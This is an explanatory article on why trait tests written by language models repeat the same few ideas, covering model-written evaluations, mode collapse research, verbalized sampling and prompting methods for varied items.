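# Repetition and narrow coverage in trait tests written by language models

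## How language models are used to write trait tests

A trait is a tendency that lasts from one conversation to the next, such as flattering users, taking risks or stating a wish for more power. A trait test for a language model is a set of questions that shows how the model tends to answer or act. Researchers now give models many of the questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, but ordinary personality questionnaires have no questions about shutdown or about copying oneself to another computer. Writing a new test by hand for every trait takes time and money, so many researchers have a language model write the questions. The model can write a thousand questions from a one-line description, but many of them may repeat the same few ideas in slightly different words.

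### Items, scales and respondents

Suppose a researcher wants to measure agreeableness and asks a language model to write five statements. A respondent will then answer yes or no to whether it would say each statement.

1. I let other people have their way when we disagree.
2. When someone wants something different from me, I usually give in.
3. I would rather yield than keep an argument going.
4. I assume that strangers mean well.
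5. I enjoy pointing out other people's mistakes.

Each statement, together with its scoring rule, is an item. The five items form a scale, which yields one score for one trait. Several scales given to the same models form a battery. The model that wrote the items is the generator, and it can also be one of the models that answer them.

Item 5 is the only reverse-keyed item. A yes counts against agreeableness, so the researcher gives the point for a no. This keeps a respondent from getting full marks just by habitually saying yes. Human questionnaires also use reverse-keyed items. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which draws its statements from questionnaires on empathy, assertiveness and similar traits, reverses each opposing statement's score before adding up the scores.

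The first three items are near-duplicates that put one question in three wordings, and together they form a duplicate group. A model that gives in easily but distrusts strangers and likes correcting people scores 3 out of 5. A model that is trusting and tactful but holds its ground scores 2, which makes it seem less agreeable. The problem lies in the set of items rather than in any one of them, because three of the five measure yielding and none measures sympathy or forgiveness, which most people would also count as agreeableness. The set therefore lacks coverage, meaning how much of the trait is represented by at least some items.

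Researchers often judge a scale by its internal consistency, which is how strongly answers to its items correlate across respondents. Consistency is high if, for example, the models that say yes to item 1 also tend to say yes to item 4 and no to item 5. Researchers usually report it as a single number, Cronbach's alpha. Answers to items 1 to 3 will correlate almost regardless of what agreeableness is, because a model that accepts one wording will mostly accept the next. These items raise alpha without measuring any more of the trait.

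The respondents are models, often many versions of one model, rather than people as in psychology. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, built a battery of 24 traits and gave it to altered versions of three models. They made each version by pushing a model towards one trait, either with instructions or examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), and then scored it on all the traits. Two traits correlate when versions that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Using 19 of the traits and 73 to 89 versions of each model, Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlations, and settled on three dimensions.

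Researchers do the same with questionnaires made for humans. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), one dimension accounts for 47.1% of the variance in scores across questionnaires. Correlations like these can come from similar items as well as from how traits are related in models. The agreeableness scale above consists mostly of statements about giving in. If a scale for deference to users did too, scores on the two scales would correlate for that reason alone.

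A person can spot repetition in five items by reading them, but a pool of a thousand needs an automatic measure of similarity. The usual measure starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text so that texts close in meaning get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, with 1 for identical direction and values near 0 for texts that have little to do with each other. Items 1 and 2 share hardly any words, but a good embedding should still place them close together. Cosine similarity can also test whether an item fits its trait. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares each item with the written definition of every trait to see whether the closest definition is that of the trait the item is meant to measure.

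### The method of Perez and colleagues

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this kind of test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a project run mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They produced 154 sets of questions, 133 of which cover what they call persona: personality traits, political and religious views, ethical positions, and stated desires, such as for power or survival.

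To build a persona set, the researchers started with a short description, such as "is agreeable". They inserted it into a fixed prompt instructing the generator to suppose a person of that description and list first-person statements that the person would agree with but others would not. The prompt ended with the opening of a bulleted list, so the generator's next words were the first statement. The researchers kept only this statement and then sampled again from the same prompt. For the other half of the set, they swapped "agree" and "disagree" to produce reverse-keyed items.

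The researchers drew 5,000 samples for each of the two labels. The model generated each sample without seeing the earlier statements, so nothing in the prompt could steer it away from an idea it had already used. Any variety had to come from randomness in the sampling, which the researchers increased by setting the temperature to 1.4. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each next word with the probabilities it has computed. A higher temperature evens out those probabilities, so rarer wordings appear more often.

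The researchers then filtered out statements with the wrong label, such as a statement meant to fit an agreeable person that such a person would reject. They used a preference model, which is trained to predict which of two replies a human would find more helpful. They gave it the question of whether the described person would agree with the statement, and used its scores for the two possible replies to calculate the probability that the intended label was right. For each label, they kept the 500 statements with the highest probability, or fewer if the preference model favored the intended label for fewer than 500, so at most 1,000 of the 10,000 samples remained. The tested model is then asked whether each statement is something it would say, and its score is the share of its answers that match the described person's.

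Perez and colleagues considered variety when they chose their settings. They tried five temperatures and five stages of the generator's training, and for each combination they generated trial sets of 32 statements on 17 traits. They measured quality as the share of statements whose label the preference model accepted, and diversity as the share of unique tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). They then standardized the two measures and chose the combination with the best average. They later used these settings for the other 116 persona sets without further tuning, though they noticed that some sets could have been generated at a higher temperature without the text becoming incoherent.

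Counting unique tokens is easy and catches a generator that writes the same sentence twice, but it doesn't reliably show whether the items test different things. The three statements about giving in would score well because they express one idea in different words.

### What the ratings could not show

Crowdworkers checked at least 100 items from each of the 133 finished sets, with three workers on every item. They judged whether the item was a good question for testing the trait, which answer was correct, and whether the correct answer was unclear. Relevance to the trait averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a majority of workers agreed with the label on 95.5% of items, and 94.5% of items were unambiguous.

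The workers could also leave comments, and some complained of repetition. One wrote that the questions "definitely followed a pattern and lacked diversity", and another that "Many felt like barely changed or reworded examples of others." A third found the items "diverse enough in terms of wording and complexity". In one set, the repetition was mostly among items with one label, which were often slight variations of each other. A worker who had rated the psychopathy set found plenty of statements about caring for others or feeling no remorse, but few in between.

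The ratings and the complaints are compatible because the form had three questions about one item at a time and no place to record repetition across items. Each of the three statements about giving in is relevant to agreeableness, clearly worded and correctly labeled, so each would deserve 5 out of 5. The workers noticed the repetition only because each of them read many items in a row. Any quality check that rates items one at a time will miss repetition, whether a person or a language model does the rating, so higher scores on it are not evidence of variety.

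Checking the set for repetition means comparing items with one another, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. The 500 statements under one label make 124,750 pairs. For a small pool, reading is still the best method; *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* reports removing duplicates by hand on the way to a final set of 260 statements. Perez and colleagues, who had well over a hundred sets, instead computed an embedding of 384 numbers for each item and plotted the items in two dimensions, so that a reader can hover over a point to see its text. In the set for political conservatism, the points fall into clusters on abortion, healthcare, climate change and other topics, which suggests some breadth of coverage, at least for this trait. The plot also shows that one label can dominate a cluster even though the set as a whole has equal numbers of both.

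The filter probably made the repetition worse. Perez and colleagues noted that ranking by label confidence limited diversity, because the preference model sometimes picked out "prototypical examples" of a trait. They offer this as an impression and did not measure it. Presumably, a preference model can be most certain about a statement that nearly restates the description, such as "I try to be kind to everyone" for an agreeable person. A statement about letting a colleague take credit for shared work is at least as informative about agreeableness, but it is less clear how an agreeable person would answer. It would therefore rank lower, and would likely be removed when only one candidate in ten is kept. The filter also scores each statement separately, so near-duplicates should get nearly equal confidence, and if one passes, most of the others will too.

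The label filter was still useful. Average label confidence rose with the workers' ratings of relevance and with their agreement on the labels, and a test full of mislabeled items would be worse than a repetitive one. But the filter was the only selection step, and it did not select for variety. Perez and colleagues suggest generating many items and then choosing a varied subset. They also recommend longer items. For a smaller group of tests on advanced AI risks, they had the generator write multiple-choice questions of several sentences, each time showing it five examples drawn at random from ten they had written by hand. These questions looked more varied to them but were somewhat lower in quality than questions from human writers, with 93% of labels correct against 97% and relevance of 4.13 against 4.39. A later audit, *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, found various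 other faults in the published sets.

### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Newer pipelines mostly generate scenarios or open questions rather than the one-line statements Perez and colleagues used, and a second model scores the answers. They differ a good deal in how they handle repetition. The simplest measure is to ask for variety in the prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) prints a prompt that tells the generator to write one example for a concept and then 120 "diverse" questions, using the example as the anchor for style and logic. Anchoring every question to the same logic works against the request for diversity, because it encourages the generator to repeat that logic.

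*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Anthropic's alignment researchers released in December 2025. The user supplies a description of a behavior and, if available, some example conversations. In the first step, a model analyzes the behavior. The second step turns this analysis into detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. The third step runs the scenarios, and a judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10.

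When Bloom's diversity setting is 0.2, a test of 50 items consists of ten distinct scenarios, each in five slightly different versions. These near-duplicates are deliberate. Gupta and colleagues compare them to see how much a score depends on incidental details. However, the 50 results are not 50 separate pieces of evidence about the trait.

Bloom also includes a meta-judge, a model that reads the results of the whole suite and rates its diversity. The workers' rating form had no such check on the full set. When Gupta and colleagues generated one 50-item suite at six diversity settings, the ratings followed the settings closely. This is good evidence that the meta-judge can detect deliberate repetition, but weaker evidence that it can detect accidental repetition, such as fifty supposedly distinct scenarios that share three or four plots. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a reimplementation of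 Bloom, also offers deliberate variations, such as a changed user name. Its documentation recommends that users read the scenarios and remove unrealistic ones, but describes no automatic search for duplicates.

Hunter and colleagues focused mostly on a different problem, overlap between traits. Their generator wrote 3,683 test questions from seed scenarios, and a model wrote two answers to each, one high in the trait and one low. They also scored these answers on the other traits. If the two answers differed strongly on more than one unintended trait, they removed the question and had a model rewrite it. They then generated new questions to fill the remaining gaps, using the surviving ones as examples. This is a more serious check on trait correlations than most batteries get. But no stage compares two questions about the same trait, and the last stage could well add repetition, since the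 generator works from earlier questions.

Two other projects do search for repetition directly. *The Shadow Self* (2026), which tests AI agents for misaligned values, embeds each scenario's background and, when two are more similar than a fixed threshold, discards one at random. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, which produced over 410,000 scenarios. From those that divided the tested models most, they selected subsets of scenarios that lie far apart from each other in embedding space, giving extra weight to scenarios that produced more disagreement.

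Zhang and colleagues also split the writing among three generators, because each tended toward different styles and topics. Gupta and colleagues found similar differences when they had four models write questions to test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote opinion questions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote policy questions. Mixing generators would even out that difference, but it would not have fixed the shortage of questions about culture, the third type they counted, because no generator produced many of these in any configuration they tried. Removing near-duplicates would not have helped either, since it only removes items.

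## Why a language model writes the same item again and again

Perez and colleagues sent the generator the same prompt many times. Calls made this way are independent, so an idea that is likely in the first call is just as likely in the hundredth.

### Repeated draws

Suppose a researcher asks for one statement about agreeableness per call, and ten ideas, such as giving in during arguments, each have a 5% chance of coming up. Thousands of rarer ideas share the remaining 50%. In 100 calls, each of the ten common ideas will come up about five times, so about 50 items will express only ten ideas, and about 40 of those items will repeat an idea already in the pool.

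A larger pool has the same proportions. With 1,000 calls, about 500 items will express the ten common ideas, roughly 50 for each. The other 500 will contain many rarer ideas, so a researcher can get more variety by generating far more items than the test needs and then removing the repeats.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent draws coincide. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all the ideas. Here the ten common ideas contribute 10 × 0.05², or 0.025, and the rare ones add almost nothing. One pair of items in 40 therefore expresses the same idea, which is about 124 of the 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100. The inverse of the collision probability is the number of equally likely ideas that would produce as many matching pairs, so this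 generator, which can express thousands of ideas, repeats itself as often as one with 40 equally likely ideas.

A generator that sees its earlier items can avoid repeating their ideas. If it writes items in batches, it sees the earlier items in the current batch but not those in previous batches.

Because each call is independent, the items a model is most likely to write come up again and again. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates on a few likely outputs even though many different ones would be acceptable, and they disagree about its cause.

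### Raters' preference for typical text

Developers train a chat model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the web and other sources, and the result is a base model. Instruction tuning then fine-tunes the base model on example requests with good answers. In preference training, developers train the model to favour the kinds of answers that raters preferred. Some models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

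Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the preference data. (This is a different team from the one that wrote the value-conflict scenarios.) Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, they will often choose the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, and leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

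reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model).

A positive α means raters reward typical text for being typical. To estimate it, the researchers used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found an α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

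But equally correct answers can differ in quality. A more probable answer may also be clearer or better organized, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect real differences in quality.

The next step is mathematical. Preference training maximizes the reward while penalizing the model for moving away from the base model, with a penalty of strength β. Among answers of equal true quality, the best solution to this problem is

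new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the differences between probabilities grow. Suppose the base model is four times as likely to write "I try to be kind to everyone" as it is to write a statement about letting a colleague take credit for shared work. With γ = 2, the first item becomes 16 times as likely as the second, and with γ = 3, 64 times. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers and is a permanent part of the model. Item writing should be particularly prone to it, because a trait has many equally good items, so typicality determines which ones the model favors.

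### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues derive a prompting method from this argument, which they call verbalized sampling. If a researcher asks for one joke about coffee, the most likely response is the most typical joke, but if the request is for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely response should be a set that resembles the range of coffee jokes in the pretraining text. Their prompt asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10, and lower thresholds give more variety.

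On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response per call, where diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between responses. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and included a plain request for five responses in a list:

| Task | One per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
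|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list gave almost all of the gain for jokes, but for poems and stories most of the gain came only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

In the experiment closest to item writing, the researchers fine-tuned smaller models separately on 1,000 mathematics problems from each prompting method, then tested them on standard mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 32.8% without this fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with problems written one per call, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

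A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), is less favorable to verbalized sampling. It compares the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. For a small Llama model, the plain request covered 92.4% and verbalized sampling 93.8%. When the instructions were in the system prompt, asking for probabilities helped both models, though GPT-4o only slightly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the model write several answers in one response, where it can see those it has already given. Asking for probabilities seems to help less reliably.

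How well the method works also depends on the model used. In the creative writing tests, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues also warn that less capable models sometimes write worse responses when given the more complicated instructions.

### Convergence before preference training

Much of the convergence comes before training on preference data, so preference data cannot be the whole explanation. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, in two sizes each. At every training stage after pretraining, they sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and computed the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request. After instruction tuning, before the models had seen any preference data, the average was already between 0.71 and 0.81. At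 the end of training it was between 0.81 and 0.84.

Preference training still made answers more alike, more so in the Tülu family than in the OLMo family. Similarity rose from 0.71 to 0.80 in the smaller Tülu model, but only from 0.79 to 0.82 in the smaller OLMo model. Later training made answers more alike in general but barely changed which requests drew the most uniform answers, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between one stage and the next.

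Fortier and colleagues left base models out of this comparison because they continue a text rather than follow a request, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the similarity came from instruction tuning itself. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model a sentence form, "[topic] is a ...", but included none of the five topics in the later test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and none of the images the model later used for them. The researchers then sampled 100 metaphors per topic. The most common image for a topic, such as a river for time, appeared in 39% of its metaphors on average.

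Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's share rose to 69% on average. When the metaphor used an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it, and the old image usually remained the most common. They conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

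That conclusion is too strong. In a follow-up, the model learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies, and an idea could easily occur that often in an instruction dataset, which can contain millions of examples. The experiment is better evidence that familiar ideas need much less training than unfamiliar ones to become dominant.

The last experiment involved no fine-tuning. The researchers gave three base models the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" to continue. The metaphors varied widely, and Llama's ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the text, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river, and 85% of OLMo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief. A few words in the style of an assistant were enough to produce something like mode collapse. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) likewise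 finds that common prompting conventions may suppress variety.

This is good evidence that a base model can already have strongly preferred answers, but it does not show where those preferences came from. Recent pretraining text probably includes many conversations with chat models, and a base model that continues an assistant's greeting may be imitating those conversations. Some of the convergence in base models could then come from the preference training of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues raise a related possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge than the other models, but they did not examine any model's pretraining data.

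### Where the explanations agree and conflict

In both accounts, the repeated ideas come from pretraining. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, typicality bias only magnifies differences that the base model already has, and in the metaphor experiments a single example mostly strengthened an image that was already common. The two groups disagree about which stage magnifies the differences most and how much variety a prompt can recover. Zhang and colleagues emphasize preference data and regard the base model's variety as largely recoverable. Fortier and colleagues see strong convergence before preference training and doubt that interventions after training will be enough.

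On the first point, the data of Zhang and colleagues support Fortier and colleagues. Zhang's team measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and its base model. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the fall came before preference training. On the second point, the same experiment supports Zhang and colleagues, because verbalized sampling kept diversity at around 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's level, even after preference training. This is compatible with the finding that base models converge under some prompts, because a base model's variety depends on the prompt. A prompt that asks for a distribution may bring out more variety than one that opens like a chat.

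A third explanation is that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B that were given the same kinds of training on different data. The reasoning version's instruction data was written by two other models, while the general version's came from a broader mix of sources. Averaged over 15 tasks, instruction tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in meaning from the reasoning version and 38% from the general version. Preference training then removed another 4% of the base model's diversity from the reasoning version and 23% from the general version. Both versions finished with little more than a third of the original diversity.

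The comparison is imperfect because developers started the general version from the reasoning version's instruction-tuned model, so it first lost variety and then regained some. It still shows that neither instruction tuning nor preference training reduces variety by a fixed amount. It also suggests how preference data could affect variety before preference training begins. The models that wrote the instruction data had presumably been through post-training themselves, and they may have passed on their narrow range of answers.

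Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. These models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, so training after pretraining does not always make diversity collapse. But they are not obviously better generators, because on creative writing they beat the base model in only about half of comparisons, while both standard versions beat it in more than 97%.

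Pretraining seems to largely determine which ideas are common, and later training how dominant they become. For a test builder, it matters more that the lost variety is in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, the reasoning version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The share of unique tokens, which Perez and colleagues measured, could likewise rise while variety in meaning falls. The loss of variety in meaning was especially large (78%) on prompts about contested values, which are closer to trait items than most of the other tasks. Turning off the model's written reasoning restored almost none of the lost variety on any task.

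### Convergence across models

A test builder could get variety by using several models if each one tended to repeat different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how far models' ideas differ. They created the 100 requests that Fortier and colleagues later used, and compared 50 answers to each from 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Random pairs from the whole collection mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they are not a fair baseline, because answers to the same request share a subject and would be more similar than random pairs even if people had written them.

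Jiang and colleagues asked the 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. The answers formed two visible clusters, a larger one centered on time as a river and a smaller one on time as a weaver. The researchers also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. These came from about eight models on average, though all 50 could have come from one model if each model had its own ideas. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

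More randomness helped only a little. The researchers raised the temperature to 2.0 and used a sampling method that drops words far less likely than the top choice to keep the text coherent. Even then, 61% of the similarities were above 0.8.

In the invented example, suppose a second generator also has ten common ideas and shares all of them with the first. Splitting the 100 calls between the two still gives about 50 items on ten ideas. If they share only five, the 50 items cover 15 ideas. A second generator helps to the extent that its common ideas differ from the first's, and a test builder can check this on a small sample from each before generating a full pool. Generators can differ in the kinds of question they write, as Gupta and colleagues found with opinion and policy questions, which is a reason to try a second one. But Jiang and colleagues' results, from models released by 2025,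 suggest that the overlap will often be large.

### Repeated templates

Items can also share a template without sharing an idea. A template is a sentence frame or scenario plot that recurs with only the details changed. "At work, I usually forgive people who let me down" and "At work, I usually assume that people mean well" have the same frame but measure different parts of agreeableness. The three earlier statements about giving in all measure one part, though their frames differ. A generator can also repeat both the frame and the idea.

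For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite web documents as mathematical word problems with solutions. The subjects varied because each document supplied its own content, but many of the outputs looked alike, a uniformity the researchers call "template collapse". Of 1,000 outputs from a Qwen 3 model, 115 began with the same introductory text, whereas the most common beginning from SmolLM2 appeared only three times.

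Counting identical openings can overstate repetition. Among 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 had the same first ten characters, and there were only 40 distinct openings, against 1,897 for SmolLM2. But the shared opening was the label "Problem:", and two problems under that label can be completely different. Even SmolLM2's most common opening appeared 3,235 times in this count. A test builder should remove labels and any wording that the prompt required before counting openings. The count may then reveal a repeated sentence frame, but it will miss scenarios that share a plot and begin differently.

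Niklaus and colleagues also found that the more uniform data was less useful for training. Models trained on SmolLM2's outputs scored higher than those trained on Qwen 3's, even though only 68% of SmolLM2's problems had complete solutions and all of Qwen 3's did. The two generators differ in other ways, so the uniform format may not be the reason. The result also doesn't carry over directly to tests, because a model in training can learn something from a flawed problem, while a flawed test item adds error to the score of every model that answers it.

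### Models that are too varied

Mode collapse is common but not universal. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a model can be too uniform only relative to some target, such as the answers of a human population. They divide the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

They compared four small chat models' answers to three large social surveys with people's answers. For three of the four models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, which is clear mode collapse. They also compared the models' solutions to programming problems with people's solutions, measuring how similar the programs were in structure instead of counting exact matches. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too uniform and others too varied. Fine-tuning on enough human answers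 brought the survey ratios close to 1 for all four models and moved the programming ratios towards 1 from both above and below.

A fine-tuned model can be too repetitive or too varied, for different reasons. When a researcher fine-tunes a model many times on different samples from the target, random differences between the resulting models raise the average collision probability, which favors repetition. But a model that starts out giving too little probability to the target's common answers can end up too varied if it has not yet learned enough from the samples. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's collision probability and the target's is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the gap vanishes as the divergence approaches zero. This divergence measures how much worse the model predicts the target's answers than the best possible model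 would.

For item writing, that guarantee is weak unless the fit is very good. In the invented example, the target's collision probability is 0.025. At a divergence of 0.01, the model's could still be as high as 0.125, which would mean five times as many repeated pairs.

Fine-tuning also needs a target distribution, and a trait test has no obvious one. A model that simulates a survey should match the answers of a population of respondents, but there is no correct share of agreeableness items that should be about giving in. A researcher could fine-tune a generator on a large bank of items written by people, but it would then tend to reproduce the bank's balance of topics, including its gaps. For a new trait, such as a wish to avoid shutdown, there may be no such bank. Too much variety is also a problem, because some of the items may then have nothing to do with the trait.

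## Prompting a model for varied items

A researcher who wants varied items has to decide what to specify about the trait in the prompt, how many items to request per call, whether to show the model its earlier items, and how to steer it toward content that is still missing. In the largest experiment so far, showing the model its earlier items reduced repetition far more than any other addition to the prompt.

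### What the prompt specifies

If the prompt names only the trait, the model tends to choose the same content each time. Russell-Lasalandra, Golino and colleagues (2026), in *The Ultimate Tutorial for AI-driven Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, asked GPT-4o five times for five items measuring conscientiousness. They varied the temperature, another sampling setting, and whether the model had instructions to act as an expert in test design. All five lists include a statement about attention to detail, and four include one about a tidy home or workspace. At a temperature of 0.5, the tidiness statement reads "I prefer to keep my living and working spaces organized and tidy", and at 1.0, "I keep my personal and work spaces organized and tidy". At 1.5 it is wordier but still about tidiness. Five responses are only an illustration, but they show that changing the settings can alter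 the wording without changing the idea.

The tutorial accompanies AIGENIE, a free software package that has a language model write items and then removes the redundant ones. Users must supply at least two attributes for each trait, which are themes the items should together cover. For conscientiousness, the tutorial uses organized, responsible, disciplined and prudent, and the prompt asks for items on each. This stops the model from writing only about tidiness. But the items can be no broader than the researcher's list, so a list without punctuality will probably produce few items about it.

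Attributes can be single words or longer descriptions, and the choice affects what the generator writes. In *What Reaches Expert Review?*, Brooks (2026) had two open models write 32,000 items for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Half of the items came from prompts that gave short names for the traits and attributes. The other half came from prompts that gave definitions and typical behaviors, and a filter rejected any item that used the names. For the attribute "curious", the filter would reject "I am a curious person", so the generator has to describe something a curious person does.

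The second set of prompts produced items that were closer in embedding space to the descriptions of behavior, as expected, because the prompts contained those descriptions. When the items were compared with one another, items for the same attribute were also more clearly separated from items for other attributes. This is useful if the attributes are supposed to be distinct, but it isn't evidence of variety, because ten rewordings of one statement about curiosity would also be clearly separated from the items about creativity. Definitions and banned words can keep items on the right subject and prevent the most obvious restatements, but preventing repetition within an attribute requires another method.

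### Showing the generator its earlier items

In *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026) tested six prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. They generated separate pools of at least 60 items for each Big Five trait at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and repeated every combination 100 times, for a total of 36,000 pools.

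The basic prompt names the trait and four attributes and asks for exactly two first-person statements per attribute. An expanded version also asks the generator to be creative and aim for breadth. Three more versions expand that prompt further with ten example items from an established questionnaire, a persona (an instruction to act as an expert in personality testing), or both. The last version has the persona, the examples, and a running list of every item the generator has already written for the trait, with an instruction not to repeat or rephrase any of them.

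The researchers requested eight items per call, so they needed at least eight calls per pool. Without the list, the generator could repeat its most common statements in every call.

Russell-Lasalandra and Golino measured repetition by the number of items that Unique Variable Analysis, an automatic method for finding redundant items, removed from each pool. These are the averages across temperatures:

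| Generator | Removed, basic prompt | Removed, prompt with list of earlier items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.1 had the worst result, with the basic prompt at a temperature of 0.5. The analysis removed an average of 41.0 items, about 68% of the pool, which leaves around 19, or fewer than five per attribute if they are spread evenly. GPT-5.1 was the newest of the four generators, so a newer model does not necessarily produce less repetition. But it made the best use of the list. GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest of the open models, made the worst use of it and still had eight redundant items per pool.

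The other additions (the persona, the examples and the expanded prompt's request for breadth) had small and inconsistent effects, and some of them increased redundancy. A general instruction to be varied apparently helps little because, in a fresh call, the generator has no record of which ideas are already in the pool. The researchers tested the list only together with the persona and examples, so its effect alone is unknown. But the same prompt without the list brought no comparable improvement, so the list is very likely responsible for most of the drop.

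The comparison between prompts is more informative than the absolute numbers, which depend on how much overlap the analysis tolerates. But the comparison also relies on embeddings, and nobody read the items to check whether they tested different things. A generator told not to repeat "I give in when a friend disagrees with me" could write about giving in to a neighbor in a dispute about a fence. The new setting may change the embedding enough that the item isn't removed, even though the idea is the same. Some of the drop from 35.9 to 2.3 could come from such changes.

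### Temperature and the structure score

Reducing redundancy doesn't help if the new items are unrelated to the trait, so Russell-Lasalandra and Golino also report a structure score. Their software builds a network from the similarities between item embeddings, finds clusters in it, and compares the clusters with the groups the items should form. The score, called normalized mutual information, is 100% if the clusters and groups match perfectly and close to 0% if they are unrelated.

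Each pool contains items for only one trait, so the paper can't be right to describe the groups as the Big Five traits. According to the tutorial, the software analyzes each trait's items separately and compares the clusters with the attributes. For extraversion, a high score means that items about being friendly, positive, assertive and energetic form four separate clusters. Someone building a battery would want to know whether extraversion items are distinguishable from agreeableness items, which the score doesn't measure.

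After the software had removed redundant and unstable items, GPT-5.1's score with the basic prompt, where each call was independent, rose with temperature, from 87.4% at 0.5 to 92.6% at 1.0 and 96.0% at 1.5. When the prompt included a list of its earlier items, the model scored about 98% at every temperature.

GPT-4o behaved differently. At a temperature of 0.5, adding the list to the prompt with persona and examples raised its score from 85.7% to 93.0%. At 1.0 the score barely changed, and at 1.5 it fell from 93.4% to 85.8%. The final pool at 1.5 was also slightly smaller than with the basic prompt, even though the list had reduced redundancy. The items were different from one another but no longer grouped by attribute. They may have gone off topic or become less coherent, and each odd item was then added to the list included in the next prompt. The paper includes no human review, so it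 can't show which explanation is right. A researcher who uses the list has little reason to raise the temperature as well.

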